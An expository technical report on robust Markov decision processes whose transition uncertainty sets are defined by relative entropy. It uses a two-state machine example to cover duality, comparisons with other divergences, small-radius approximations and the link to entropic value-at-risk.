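# Robust Markov decision processes with relative-entropy uncertainty sets

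## Planning when transition probabilities are uncertain

A robust Markov decision process models decision-making over time when the planner does not fully trust the model's probabilities. The planner specifies a set of possible probability distributions and looks for the course of action that does best under the worst distribution in the set. In the version this report covers, the set contains every distribution close enough to a central estimate, as measured by relative entropy, a quantity from information theory.

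### Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that moves among a finite number of states. In each period the planner sees the current state s, takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A reward t periods away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given period. The model dates from the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, when the typical problem was managing an inventory (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

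A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function v^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for a planner who starts in state s and follows π. The best achievable value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ], with the sum running over next states s′.

The value of a state is the reward from the best action now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution. Picking a maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomisation. Starting from any guess for v and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side converges to the solution. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

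Take a machine with two states, working and broken. A working machine can run hard, which earns 10 and breaks it with probability 0.3, or run gently, which earns 8 and breaks it with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns nothing for one period and then works again. Let γ be 0.9. If the planner always uses a mode with reward r and breakdown probability b, the value of a working machine comes out as

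v(working) = 10r / (1 + 0.9b).

The value is 78.7 for always running hard and 73.4 for always running gently, so the planner should run hard. Running gently for one period and then returning to running hard lowers the value by only about 0.6, compared with 5.3 for running gently forever.

### What estimation error does to a plan

The figure of 0.3 is usually estimated from a record of past breakdowns. Iyengar (2002) wrote in *Robust dynamic programming* that the usual practice is to ignore the statistical error and optimise as though the estimate were the truth, and warned that this can seriously degrade performance.

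Part of the problem is that an optimiser picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may be high because the action is good or because the data happen to overstate its value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth zero, each with an independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimate with standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 even though each estimate is unbiased.

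*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) measured the error in value estimates using a mail-order firm's records of 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Customers were sorted into 64 states by how recently, how often and how expensively they had bought, and the action was to mail a catalogue or not. For the firm's existing mailing policy, which was fixed in advance, the estimates had almost no bias: those from subsamples of about 657,000 observations averaged $28.65, against $28.54 from the full data, with a standard deviation of $0.97. When a policy was instead optimised on about 1.6 million observations, its estimated value was higher on those observations than on held-out data, on average by 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59.

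Evaluating a policy on held-out data corrects the forecast but does not improve the policy. In the same experiments, policies from subsamples earned less than the policy from the full data, and Mannor and colleagues had no general remedy for this loss. The Bellman equation worsens the disappointment by taking a maximum in every state at every step. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, therefore expect it to persist through the whole planning period, whereas in a one-off decision it would occur once.

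The other part of the trouble is that errors compound. Each step of the recursion takes a value that is already wrong and averages it with probabilities that are also wrong. The standard bound on the damage is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. Suppose that the rewards are exact and that, at every state and action, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most ε. Then for any fixed policy

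error in value ≤ γ ε R_max / (2(1 − γ)²),

where R_max is the largest reward. The term 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of periods that matter to the planner, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

The lemma's bound is loose, though. If the machine's breakdown probability under hard running is 0.5 rather than 0.3, then ε is 0.4 and the lemma allows an error of 180, although the actual error is 9.8 and no value in this problem can exceed 100. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) attribute the looseness to the usual proof, which overstates how probability errors build up from one period to the next, and they derive a tight bound.

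Long horizons amplify estimation error, but in the catalogue data the effect was modest until the discount factor γ came very close to one. With about 1.6 million observations per subsample, the standard deviation of the estimated value stayed between 3.3% and 3.6% for γ from 0.5 to 0.98, and reached 5.3% only at 0.996.

### Relative entropy

To say which alternatives to an estimate deserve attention, the planner needs a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The relative entropy of q with respect to p, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

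D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Let p be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and q a fair coin. Then

D(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.255 − 0.168 = 0.087.

Swapping the coins changes the relative entropy to 0.082. Because the order of its arguments matters, relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

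This number is the average amount by which one toss of the fair coin raises the log-likelihood of "fair" relative to "0.3". Ten tosses add up to 0.87 on average, which corresponds to odds of only about 2.4 to 1. A hundred tosses add up to 8.7, or odds of about 6,000 to 1. Two models with a small relative entropy are therefore hard to distinguish using a short record, so a planner who has only a short record has reason to worry about such alternatives.

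### The max-min objective

The estimated or assumed transition probabilities p are the nominal model. Around them the planner places an uncertainty set 𝒰, the collection of transition models against which the policy has to do well. The robust problem is

max over π, min over q in 𝒰, of E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the expectation is over trajectories that π and q generate together. It is common to picture the inner minimum as the move of an adversary, who sees the policy and then picks the worst model in the set. The resulting number is the policy's robust value. Papers that count costs instead of rewards write min-max, and nothing of substance changes.

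If the factory has run the machine gently for years but hard for only a few weeks, the planner might allow the adversary a relative entropy of 0.087 for hard running and 0.012 for gentle running. From the coin calculation, the breakdown probability under hard running can then rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Under gentle running, it can rise from 0.1 to about 0.15.

| Mode | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
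|---|---|---|
| Run hard | 78.7 | 69.0 |
| Run gently | 73.4 | 70.5 |

The robust planner runs gently. If the nominal model was right all along, this gives up 5.3.

The decision changed because the data support the two breakdown estimates unequally, not because a robust plan always uses the gentler mode. If both modes have the same allowance of 0.087, the breakdown probability under gentle running can rise to about 0.245. The worst-case value of gentle running then falls to 65.5, and running hard is again the better choice.

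If the true model lies in 𝒰, a robust policy earns at least its robust value. So if the planner builds 𝒰 from data by a method that captures the true model with probability 95%, then, as Grand-Clément notes, this guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. If 𝒰 is needlessly large, the robust value is still a valid lower bound, but a low one, and the policy may perform poorly under every plausible model.

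A Bayesian planner instead puts a prior probability on each candidate model and maximises the average value across them. Suppose hard running breaks the machine with probability either 0.3 or 0.5, at even odds, while the 0.1 for gentle running is certain. The Bayesian then runs the machine hard, because this averages 73.9 against 73.4 for running it gently. The decision flips if the probability of the 0.3 case falls below about 45%. A planner with a defensible view on which side of 45% that probability lies ought to use it, but the max-min rule ignores it. Proponents of the robust approach object that planners often have no such view. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the Bayesian method requires the whole prior distribution over transition matrices, which makes it hard to apply in practice.

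Max-min planning also differs from risk aversion in the everyday sense. Even when every probability is known exactly, the machine might break tomorrow or run for a month, and a risk-averse planner would accept a worse average outcome to narrow that spread. The robust planner defined here would not, because it considers only the mean outcome within each candidate model. Decision analysts use "risk" or "uncertainty" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when they are not. The term "uncertainty set" is therefore confusing, since the set describes ambiguity, and some papers call it an "ambiguity set".

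Mannor and colleagues make a corresponding statistical distinction between internal variance, which comes from the randomness of individual transitions under a known model, and parametric variance, which comes from having estimated the model. A firm with a million customers can ignore internal variance, since good and bad luck average out across customers, but it cannot ignore parametric variance, because one wrong estimate affects all of them at once. Robustness to model error and risk aversion are nevertheless closely related mathematically. When relative entropy measures the difference between models, a worst case over models can, under certain conditions, be rewritten as a formula for risk aversion under a single model.

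### Where the approach comes from

The precursor is *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which treats the max-min problem, its optimistic max-max counterpart and the Bayesian problem, and uses the first two to bound the value of the third. In its max-min model, the transition probabilities lie in a polytope, a region with flat faces. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) takes a similar approach, constraining the transition probabilities for each state and action with a finite list of linear inequalities.

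Iyengar objected that nobody had explained how to construct the polytope in polytope models, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui added a statistical objection. The simplest polytope gives each probability its own interval, so many probabilities can take their least favourable values at once. Sampling error rarely causes this, so the resulting policies are very conservative.

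Three lines of work from around 2000 replaced this view. In stochastic control, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) limited the relative entropy of the disturbances acting on a system over its whole run. In operations research, Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) extended the Bellman equation to uncertainty sets with a suitable structure, including sets built from relative entropy, which require little extra computation. Iyengar drew directly on the third line, the economics of ambiguity. There, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms under which a person ranks choices by their worst expected utility over a set of priors, and Hansen and Sargent brought robust control with relative entropy into macroeconomics. Iyengar's reservation was that the economists' work justified using a set of priors without showing how to choose the set or solve the resulting problem efficiently.

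## Which models a relative-entropy ball contains

In the machine example, the adversary had an allowance of relative entropy at each state and action. Call this allowance the radius δ. The distributions that the adversary can choose from form the KL ball

{ q : D(q‖p) ≤ δ },

where p is the nominal distribution over next states. For hard running, p puts 0.3 on a breakdown and δ is 0.087, so the ball contains every breakdown probability from 0.124 to 0.5. With more than two possible next states, the ball is a rounded region around p. It is convex, meaning that any average of two models in the ball is also in the ball.

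### Reweighting known outcomes

Each next state x contributes q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) to the relative entropy. If p(x) is zero and q(x) is positive, this term is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains q. If q(x) is zero, the term is zero by convention, whatever p(x) is. The adversary can therefore shift probability among the outcomes that are possible under the nominal model and remove some of them, but it cannot add new ones. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, call removing an outcome "suppressing" it and adding one "popping" it.

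Swapping the arguments gives the reverse set, { q : D(p‖q) ≤ δ }. A model q in this set can "pop" an outcome by giving it positive probability when p(x) = 0. That outcome contributes nothing to the sum, so popping affects the divergence only by taking probability from the other outcomes. The set contains no model that "suppresses" an outcome, because the divergence is infinite if q(x) = 0 where p(x) > 0.

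The two sets differ little when every outcome is reasonably common. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.087, the reverse set contains breakdown probabilities from 0.138 to 0.506, almost the same interval as before. The sets differ more when some outcome is rare or missing from the data.

### The likelihood region

If p holds the observed frequencies in n recorded transitions from one state under one action, the reverse set consists of all models whose log-likelihood is within nδ of the maximum. The log-likelihood of a candidate model q is n Σ p(x) log q(x), which is largest at q = p and lower by n D(p‖q) at any other q.

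Nilim and El Ghaoui start from this region and call it the likelihood model. They require the log-likelihood of a whole transition matrix to exceed some level, and from this they derive a bound on D(p‖q) for each row. Each row is allowed the entire shortfall in log-likelihood, as though every other row fitted the data perfectly, so combining the rows gives a larger set than the original region. Nilim and El Ghaoui use "relative entropy model" for the version with the arguments exchanged, which is the KL ball. Some authors use "KL divergence" for the reverse order, so readers need to check the definition in each paper.

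Now suppose that every recorded transition was good, so p puts probability 1 on "good" and 0 on "bad". The KL ball then contains only p itself, at any radius. In the reverse set, D(p‖q) = −log q(good), so the constraint becomes q(good) ≥ exp(−δ), and the probability of a bad outcome can be as high as

1 − exp(−δ).

This can change a plan. Suppose the factory tries a new mode three times, earns 10 each time and sees no breakdown. The estimated breakdown probability is then zero, so the mode has an estimated value of 100. Its robust value over the KL ball is also 100 for every δ, so a planner who uses that ball would switch to the new mode. The reverse set with δ = 1 contains every model under which three runs without a breakdown had a probability of at least 5%. It allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.63, which lowers the robust value to 63.7, well below the roughly 70 that gentle running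 guarantees.

The reverse set can also be very pessimistic when data are scarce. Love and Bayraksan tested it on a power-planning problem in which the planner sizes two generators before learning the demand and whether the generators will work. In one run, their data contained one observation of each of the six scenarios except the most expensive, which had none. With a radius meant to give 95% confidence, the worst-case distribution gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 0.63.

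A planner can keep the KL ball and still guard against unseen outcomes by giving them a small positive probability in the nominal model. Nilim and El Ghaoui require a strictly positive nominal distribution for the KL ball, but the maximum-likelihood estimate they offer as an example gives zero probability to any next state missing from the data. For the likelihood model, they describe a variant with a prior distribution, which in effect adds fictitious observations to the counts. The same adjustment works for the centre of a KL ball. The worst case depends on the size of the adjustment, but much less than proportionally. With δ = 0.087, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.074, a probability of 0.001 to 0.034, and a probability of one in a million to about 0.01, so cutting the assumed probability by a factor of 10,000 cuts the worst case only by a factor of about seven.

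### When the probabilities stop mattering

As δ grows, the KL ball eventually contains every distribution over the outcomes that are possible under p. The proof takes two steps. First, putting all the probability on a single outcome s costs

D(q‖p) = 1 · log(1/p(s)) = log(1/p(s)).

No distribution q over the possible successors has a larger relative entropy with respect to p than the point mass on the least likely one. The relative entropy is the sum of Σ q(x) log q(x) and Σ q(x) log(1/p(x)). The first term is never positive, and the second is an average of the numbers log(1/p(x)), so it is at most log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability. Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), the ball contains every such distribution, and the adversary can send the system to any possible successor with certainty.

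Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, define p_min as the smallest positive transition probability across all states and actions. They show that above this threshold the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min v(s′) ],

where the minimum runs over all s′ with p(s′|s, a) > 0. This is worst-path planning, in which the planner maximises the lowest total reward that any possible path could produce. The solution depends on which transitions are possible but no longer on how likely they are. In the machine example p_min is 0.1, so the threshold is 2.30. Beyond it, both modes break down in every period that the machine works. Running hard is then worth 52.6 and running gently 42.1, so the most pessimistic planner runs hard, because there is no longer any breakdown to avoid by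 being gentle.

The threshold rises slowly as outcomes become rarer. It is 4.6 when p_min is 0.01 and 13.8 when p_min is one in a million.

At a single state and action, the collapse can happen at a much smaller radius. The adversary can move all probability to the successors with the lowest value if δ is at least log(1/p(worst)), a condition given by Iyengar, where p(worst) is the total nominal probability of those successors. This threshold is small when they are very likely. Take a state that earns nothing and in each period has a 1% chance of moving to a state that earns 1 forever. Staying put has probability 0.99, so a radius of log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, is enough to remove the chance of escape. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of the state from 0.83 to zero. For the undiscounted case, Wang and Atia (2026) point out in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward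 Markov Decision Processes* that the long-run average reward in such a problem is 1 for every positive escape probability and 0 when that probability is zero.

Below the threshold, the worst case gives every outcome positive probability. The ball also contains models that remove just one outcome, but these are never the worst case. The function q log q is infinitely steep at zero, so giving a missing outcome a tiny probability lowers the relative entropy enough for the adversary to do more damage by shifting probability elsewhere. In Love and Bayraksan's power-planning problem, for example, six scenarios are equally likely, so the threshold is log 6, or 1.79. At δ = 0.92, the worst case put probability 0.72 on the costliest scenario and between 0.005 and 0.15 on each of the others. In their plots for larger radii, the probabilities of the other five drop to zero together.

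### Other ways to measure distance

The usual alternatives to relative entropy are total variation, chi-square and Wasserstein distance. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses all four.

Total variation is half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)|, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event. A total variation ball can contain models that give positive probability to outcomes with zero probability under the nominal model. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that most of the literature uses a restricted version that excludes such models.

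The chi-square divergence is Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x). Because it divides by p(x), it rules out outcomes that have zero probability under p, as the KL ball does. A second version divides by q(x) instead and allows them. In the first version, the worst-case distribution drops outcomes one at a time, unlike in the KL ball. In the power-planning problem, at the same nominal confidence level, it gave zero probability to the three lowest-cost scenarios, while the KL worst case gave all six scenarios positive probability.

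The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It is the only one of these measures that depends on how close the states are to each other. Suppose a shop has recorded daily demands of 3, 5 and 8. A KL ball around these data contains only models that reweight those three numbers. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 also contains models in which demand is sometimes 4 or 6, but none that move more than a little probability from 5 to 50, because it would have to move a distance of 45.

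This matters most when states are continuous. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) notes that a KL ball centred on a discrete distribution contains no continuous ones. If the planner centres the ball on a finite sample of a continuous quantity, the true model is outside it at every radius. Ou and Bi list the fixed support among the obvious limitations of such divergences and regard Wasserstein distance as a good substitute. But the planner must then supply a distance between states, and some problems have no natural one; for example, it is hard to say how far a lapsed catalogue customer is from a frequent buyer.

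| Set | New outcomes | Distance between states | Finding the worst case at one state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | no | ignored | search over one variable |
| Reverse KL | yes | ignored | search over one variable |
| Total variation | yes, unless restricted | ignored | sorting |
| Chi-square, dividing by p | no | ignored | sorting |
| Wasserstein | yes | used | optimisation over pairs of states |

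For the KL ball, each step of the one-variable search takes time proportional to the number of states, S. The gap in computing time widens when the adversary has one budget per state, shared across all actions. For relative entropy, *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) reduces the core subproblem to a single variable, whereas a general-purpose solver would take time roughly proportional to S^3. The bound in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) is linear in S, apart from logarithmic factors, and very small transition probabilities barely affect it. For Wasserstein sets, *First-Order Methods* reports that ordinary value iteration takes time proportional to S^4.5 × A^3.5 × N^3.5, again up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and N the number of sampled transition models. That paper proposes a faster method for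 this reason, so the figure is not a lower limit.

### Which set contains which

Two inequalities relate the KL ball to its neighbours. Because log(1 + x) ≤ x, relative entropy never exceeds the chi-square divergence:

D(q‖p) ≤ Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x).

Any model within chi-square divergence δ of p is therefore also within relative entropy δ, so the chi-square ball lies inside the KL ball of the same radius. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound from the other side:

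D(q‖p) ≥ ½ ( Σ |q(x) − p(x)| )².

The KL ball thus lies inside the total variation ball of radius √(δ/2), where the absolute differences sum to at most √(2δ).

Iyengar proposes both neighbouring sets as approximations to the KL ball. He calls the chi-square set an inner, "i.e. conservative", approximation, but because it lies inside the KL ball, it is less pessimistic and so not the safe choice for a planner who wants a guarantee. If the KL ball contains the true model with probability 95%, the chi-square ball of the same radius may contain it with lower probability.

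Iyengar's second set bounds the sum of absolute differences by √(2 ln 2 · δ), and he calls it an outer approximation. That bound is correct for relative entropy measured in bits, but his other formulas use natural logarithms, for which the bound has to be √(2δ). In the machine example, the model with a breakdown probability of 0.5 under hard running is on the edge of the KL ball, and its absolute differences sum to 0.4. Iyengar's bound of 0.35 wrongly excludes this model, while the corrected bound of 0.42 includes it.

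The choice of uncertainty set can change the plan. The next table uses the earlier radii, 0.087 for hard running and 0.012 for gentle running, and its last row uses the corrected constant.

| Set | Highest breakdown probability, hard | Worst-case value, hard | Highest breakdown probability, gentle | Worst-case value, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.435 | 71.9 | 0.133 | 71.5 |
| KL ball | 0.500 | 69.0 | 0.150 | 70.5 |
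| Absolute differences | 0.509 | 68.6 | 0.177 | 69.0 |

With the chi-square set, the planner goes back to running hard. Part of the difference arises because, for small changes, the chi-square divergence is about twice the relative entropy. Doubling the chi-square radius brings the two sets close together, but the chi-square ball is then no longer guaranteed to lie inside the relative-entropy ball.

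The outer set, which is based on absolute differences, is a good approximation here because breakdowns are fairly common. For an outcome with nominal probability 0.001, the KL ball of radius 0.087 allows a probability of at most 0.034, but the outer set allows up to 0.21. The outer set allows almost as much for an outcome that has never occurred.

### Arguments for and against the KL ball

The main argument against centring a KL ball on observed frequencies is that the ball may exclude the true model, whatever its radius. If a successor state has true probability 0.01, a sample of 100 transitions has a 0.37 probability of missing it, and the true model then lies outside every KL ball around the estimate. A robust value computed from such a ball does not guarantee performance under the true model, which matters when planning from fixed datasets with few observations of some actions.

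The reverse set also has a statistical advantage when the nominal model is estimated from counts. If the true distribution is q, the probability that n observations produce frequencies close to p shrinks roughly like exp(−n D(p‖q)). The reverse set therefore contains the models under which the observed frequencies would not have been too improbable. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn that the reverse set is asymptotically the least pessimistic way to make the probability of an over-optimistic estimate fall exponentially with n. The advantage is weaker for a fixed confidence level, because a broader class of divergences has similar guarantees.

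The KL ball is more attractive when the planner knows which transitions are possible. In a queue that gains or loses at most one customer per period, a model in which ten customers vanish at once is wrong, and guarding against it wastes reward. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) develops a rival approach but acknowledges that relative entropy can be preferable when the planner is confident of the support.

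Love and Bayraksan go further and recommend sets that keep scenarios with zero nominal probability at zero when the scenarios come only from observation and little theory suggests others. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) similarly uses relative entropy because it excludes unobserved values. This advice seems too optimistic for a Markov decision process. The planner usually has a list of states and has seen other actions lead to the bad ones, so three trials of a new mode without a breakdown are weak evidence that the mode cannot break the machine.

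The statistical argument for the reverse set does not apply when the nominal model is a simulator or an engineer's description, because there are no counts from which to form a likelihood. The planner must then decide which departures from the model are plausible. The KL ball suits a planner who trusts the list of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

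## Computing the worst-case expectation

Every step of robust value iteration needs the lowest expected value of the next state that the adversary can bring about. For a KL ball, this is

min E_q[V] over all q with D(q‖p) ≤ δ,

where V(x) is the current estimate of the value of successor x, and E_q[V] is the sum of q(x)V(x). The adversary has as many probabilities to choose as there are successors, but the problem reduces to a search over a single number.

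Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal expectation is 9. If δ is 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to about 0.257, which lowers the expectation to 7.43. Trial and error would find this answer with two successors, but the method below works for any number.

### The Donsker–Varadhan identity

It helps to begin with an easier problem. The adversary may now choose any distribution, but pays a price λ > 0 for each unit of relative entropy. The Donsker–Varadhan identity gives the result:

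min over q of { E_q[V] + λ D(q‖p) } = −λ log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ].

The minimum occurs at the exponentially tilted distribution

q_λ(x) = p(x) exp(−V(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ].

The proof is short when there are finitely many successors. It follows Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, who treats the equivalent maximisation problem for probability densities. Let q be any distribution with finite relative entropy to p. The definition of q_λ implies that log(q_λ(x)/p(x)) = −V(x)/λ − log Z for every possible successor, so

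D(q‖p) = D(q‖q_λ) + Σ q(x) log( q_λ(x)/p(x) ) = D(q‖q_λ) − E_q[V]/λ − log Z.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_q[V] + λ D(q‖p) = −λ log Z + λ D(q‖q_λ).

Only the last term on the right depends on q. It is never negative, because log y ≤ y − 1 and therefore

−D(q‖q_λ) = Σ q(x) log( q_λ(x)/q(x) ) ≤ Σ ( q_λ(x) − q(x) ) ≤ 0,

with the sums running over the x for which q(x) > 0. It is zero only when q = q_λ, which completes the proof.

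For a given λ, tilting changes the odds between any two successors by a factor that depends only on the difference in their values. In the example, it multiplies the odds of the bad state by exp(10/λ). At λ = 5, this factor is about 7.4, which raises the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.45. When λ is very large, the penalty on relative entropy keeps the adversary from changing p much, and the right-hand side of the identity approaches the ordinary mean. As λ falls to zero, the right-hand side approaches the lowest value among the possible successors.

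### From a price to a limit

The robust problem sets a limit on relative entropy, not a price. Lagrange duality connects the two. For any q in the ball, D(q‖p) − δ is zero or negative, so adding λ times this quantity cannot raise the total:

E_q[V] ≥ E_q[V] + λ( D(q‖p) − δ ) ≥ −λ log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ.

The second inequality is the Donsker–Varadhan identity. Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on the robust expectation, even a badly chosen one. The best of these bounds is

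max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ },

where the objective at λ = 0 is its limit, the lowest value among the possible successors. Iyengar derives this formula for robust dynamic programming. (In the technical report, a minus sign disappears from an exponent midway through the proof, but the stated result is correct.)

The best bound is exact if some distribution satisfies the constraint with strict inequality, a standard condition that Petersen takes from an optimisation textbook. The nominal model does so whenever δ > 0, because its relative entropy to itself is zero. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the bound is also exact for nominal distributions that are not discrete.

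With finitely many successors, the relative entropy D(q_λ‖p) of the tilted distribution falls continuously as λ rises, from near the collapse threshold log(1/p(worst)) towards zero. Here p(worst) is the nominal probability of the lowest-valued successors. The rate of decrease is Var(V)/λ³, with the variance taken under q_λ. If δ is between these extremes, exactly one λ makes D(q_λ‖p) equal to δ. At that λ, both inequalities above become equalities for q = q_λ, so the tilted distribution is the worst case and the bound is exact.

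If δ is at or above the threshold, every positive λ leaves some of the allowance unused, so the objective falls as λ rises and its maximum is at λ = 0. In the example, the threshold is log 10, or 2.30, and beyond it the robust expectation is zero. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017) prove in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* that the same condition separates the two cases for general distributions.

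At δ = 0 the ball contains only p, and the robust expectation equals the nominal mean. The formula still approaches this mean as λ → ∞, but no finite λ attains it unless all successors have the same value.

If a model has infinitely many successors, E_p[exp(−V/λ)] must also be finite for some λ > 0. Otherwise, the worst-case expectation of V is −∞ at any positive radius. This happens, for example, when the planner faces a log-normal cost. The cost has a finite mean under p, but shifting a tiny amount of probability into the upper tail can raise that mean without limit.

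### The example from both sides

The primal calculation starts from the worst-case distribution. With a probability of 0.257 on the bad state, the relative entropy is

0.257 log(0.257/0.1) + 0.743 log(0.743/0.9) ≈ 0.243 − 0.142 ≈ 0.100,

so the adversary has used the whole allowance. The expectation is 0.743 × 10 = 7.43.

Tilting multiplies the odds of the bad state by exp(10/λ). The odds went from 0.111 to 0.346, a factor of 3.11, so 10/λ = log 3.11 ≈ 1.135 and λ ≈ 8.81. The dual objective at this λ is

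−8.81 × log(0.9 × exp(−1.135) + 0.1) − 8.81 × 0.1 ≈ 8.31 − 0.88 = 7.43.

The two calculations agree. The next table shows what other values of λ would give.

| λ | Tilted probability of the bad state | Relative entropy | −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] | Lower bound, after subtracting λδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.943 | 1.958 | 4.49 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 7.53 | 7.03 |
| 8.81 | 0.257 | 0.100 | 8.31 | 7.43 |
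| 20 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 8.74 | 6.74 |

At λ = 20 the tilted distribution is inside the ball, so its expectation, 8.45, is an upper bound on the robust expectation. The robust expectation must then be between 6.74 and 8.45. In general the gap between the two bounds is λ(δ − D(q_λ‖p)), which a program can use to decide when to stop.

A small increase in the radius δ lowers the robust expectation by about the best λ times that increase, so moving δ from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers it by about 0.09 here. Because λ is in the same units as V, doubling all the values doubles λ and leaves the worst-case distribution unchanged. If the planner instead holds λ fixed and lets the relative entropy vary, doubling the values does change the worst-case distribution.

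### Small radii

For small δ there is an approximation that needs only the mean m and variance σ² of V under the nominal model. When λ is large,

−λ log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ] ≈ m − σ²/(2λ).

Subtracting λδ and maximising over λ gives λ ≈ σ/√(2δ), and the robust expectation becomes

m − √(2δσ²).

In the example, the variance is 9, so the approximation is 9 − √1.8 ≈ 7.66. This is 0.23 higher than the exact answer, so it is too optimistic. The approximate λ is 6.71, compared with the exact value of 8.81.

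Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the next term in the expansion, which for a worst case over rewards is κδ/(3σ²), where κ is the third central moment, the nominal expectation of (V − m)³. A rare bad outcome makes κ negative. Here κ is −72, so the correction is −0.27 and the estimate becomes 7.39, which is 0.04 below the exact value. At δ = 0.01, the simple formula gives 8.576, the corrected one gives 8.549, and the exact value is 8.551.

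The sign of κ matters more than the size of these errors suggests. Robust planning matters mostly when a bad outcome is possible but unlikely, and in that case the mean-and-variance formula understates the danger. When the rare outcome is unusually good, the formula is too pessimistic.

The formula is exact at every radius if V has a normal distribution under the nominal model. The worst-case distribution is then also normal, with the same variance and a mean lower by √(2δσ²), a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Hu and Hong (2013). The formula also gives the worst case over a chi-square ball of radius 2δ, the type of set used in Iyengar's paper, as long as the minimiser has no negative probabilities.

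Because the reduction in the expectation grows roughly with the square root of the radius, even a small radius can have a substantial effect. In the example, a radius of 0.001 lowers the expectation by 0.14, and a radius a hundred times larger lowers it by 1.57, only about eleven times as much. A planner therefore cannot assume that a tiny radius is harmless, particularly when the loss recurs in every period.

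### Entropic value-at-risk

Finance has its own name for the same quantity. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it as a measure of the risk of a random loss in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). The starting point is ordinary value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability at most α. Computing it exactly is often hard, but the Chernoff inequality bounds the tail of a loss X:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ exp(−θa) E[ exp(θX) ] for every θ > 0.

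Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for a gives an upper bound on value-at-risk. Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, is the lowest such bound:

EVaR = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) log( E[ exp(θX) ] / α ).

Now let the loss be X = −V and write θ = 1/λ. The expression becomes the negative of the dual formula, with

δ = −log α.

The robust expectation of V is therefore minus the EVaR of −V. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) writes the measure directly for rewards, as a supremum over entropic utilities, which is the maximum over λ above. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) uses α for the tail probability, as here, while *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) uses it for the confidence level, which makes the radius log(1/(1 − α)).

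A radius of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.905, far from the 5% or 1% tails that risk managers usually examine. A 5% tail corresponds to a radius of 3.0, which is above the collapse threshold in the example and would reduce the worst-case expectation to zero. The level α describes the tail of the outcome under p, not the probability that the true model lies outside the ball, so setting α to 0.05 does not produce a 95% confidence set for the transition probabilities.

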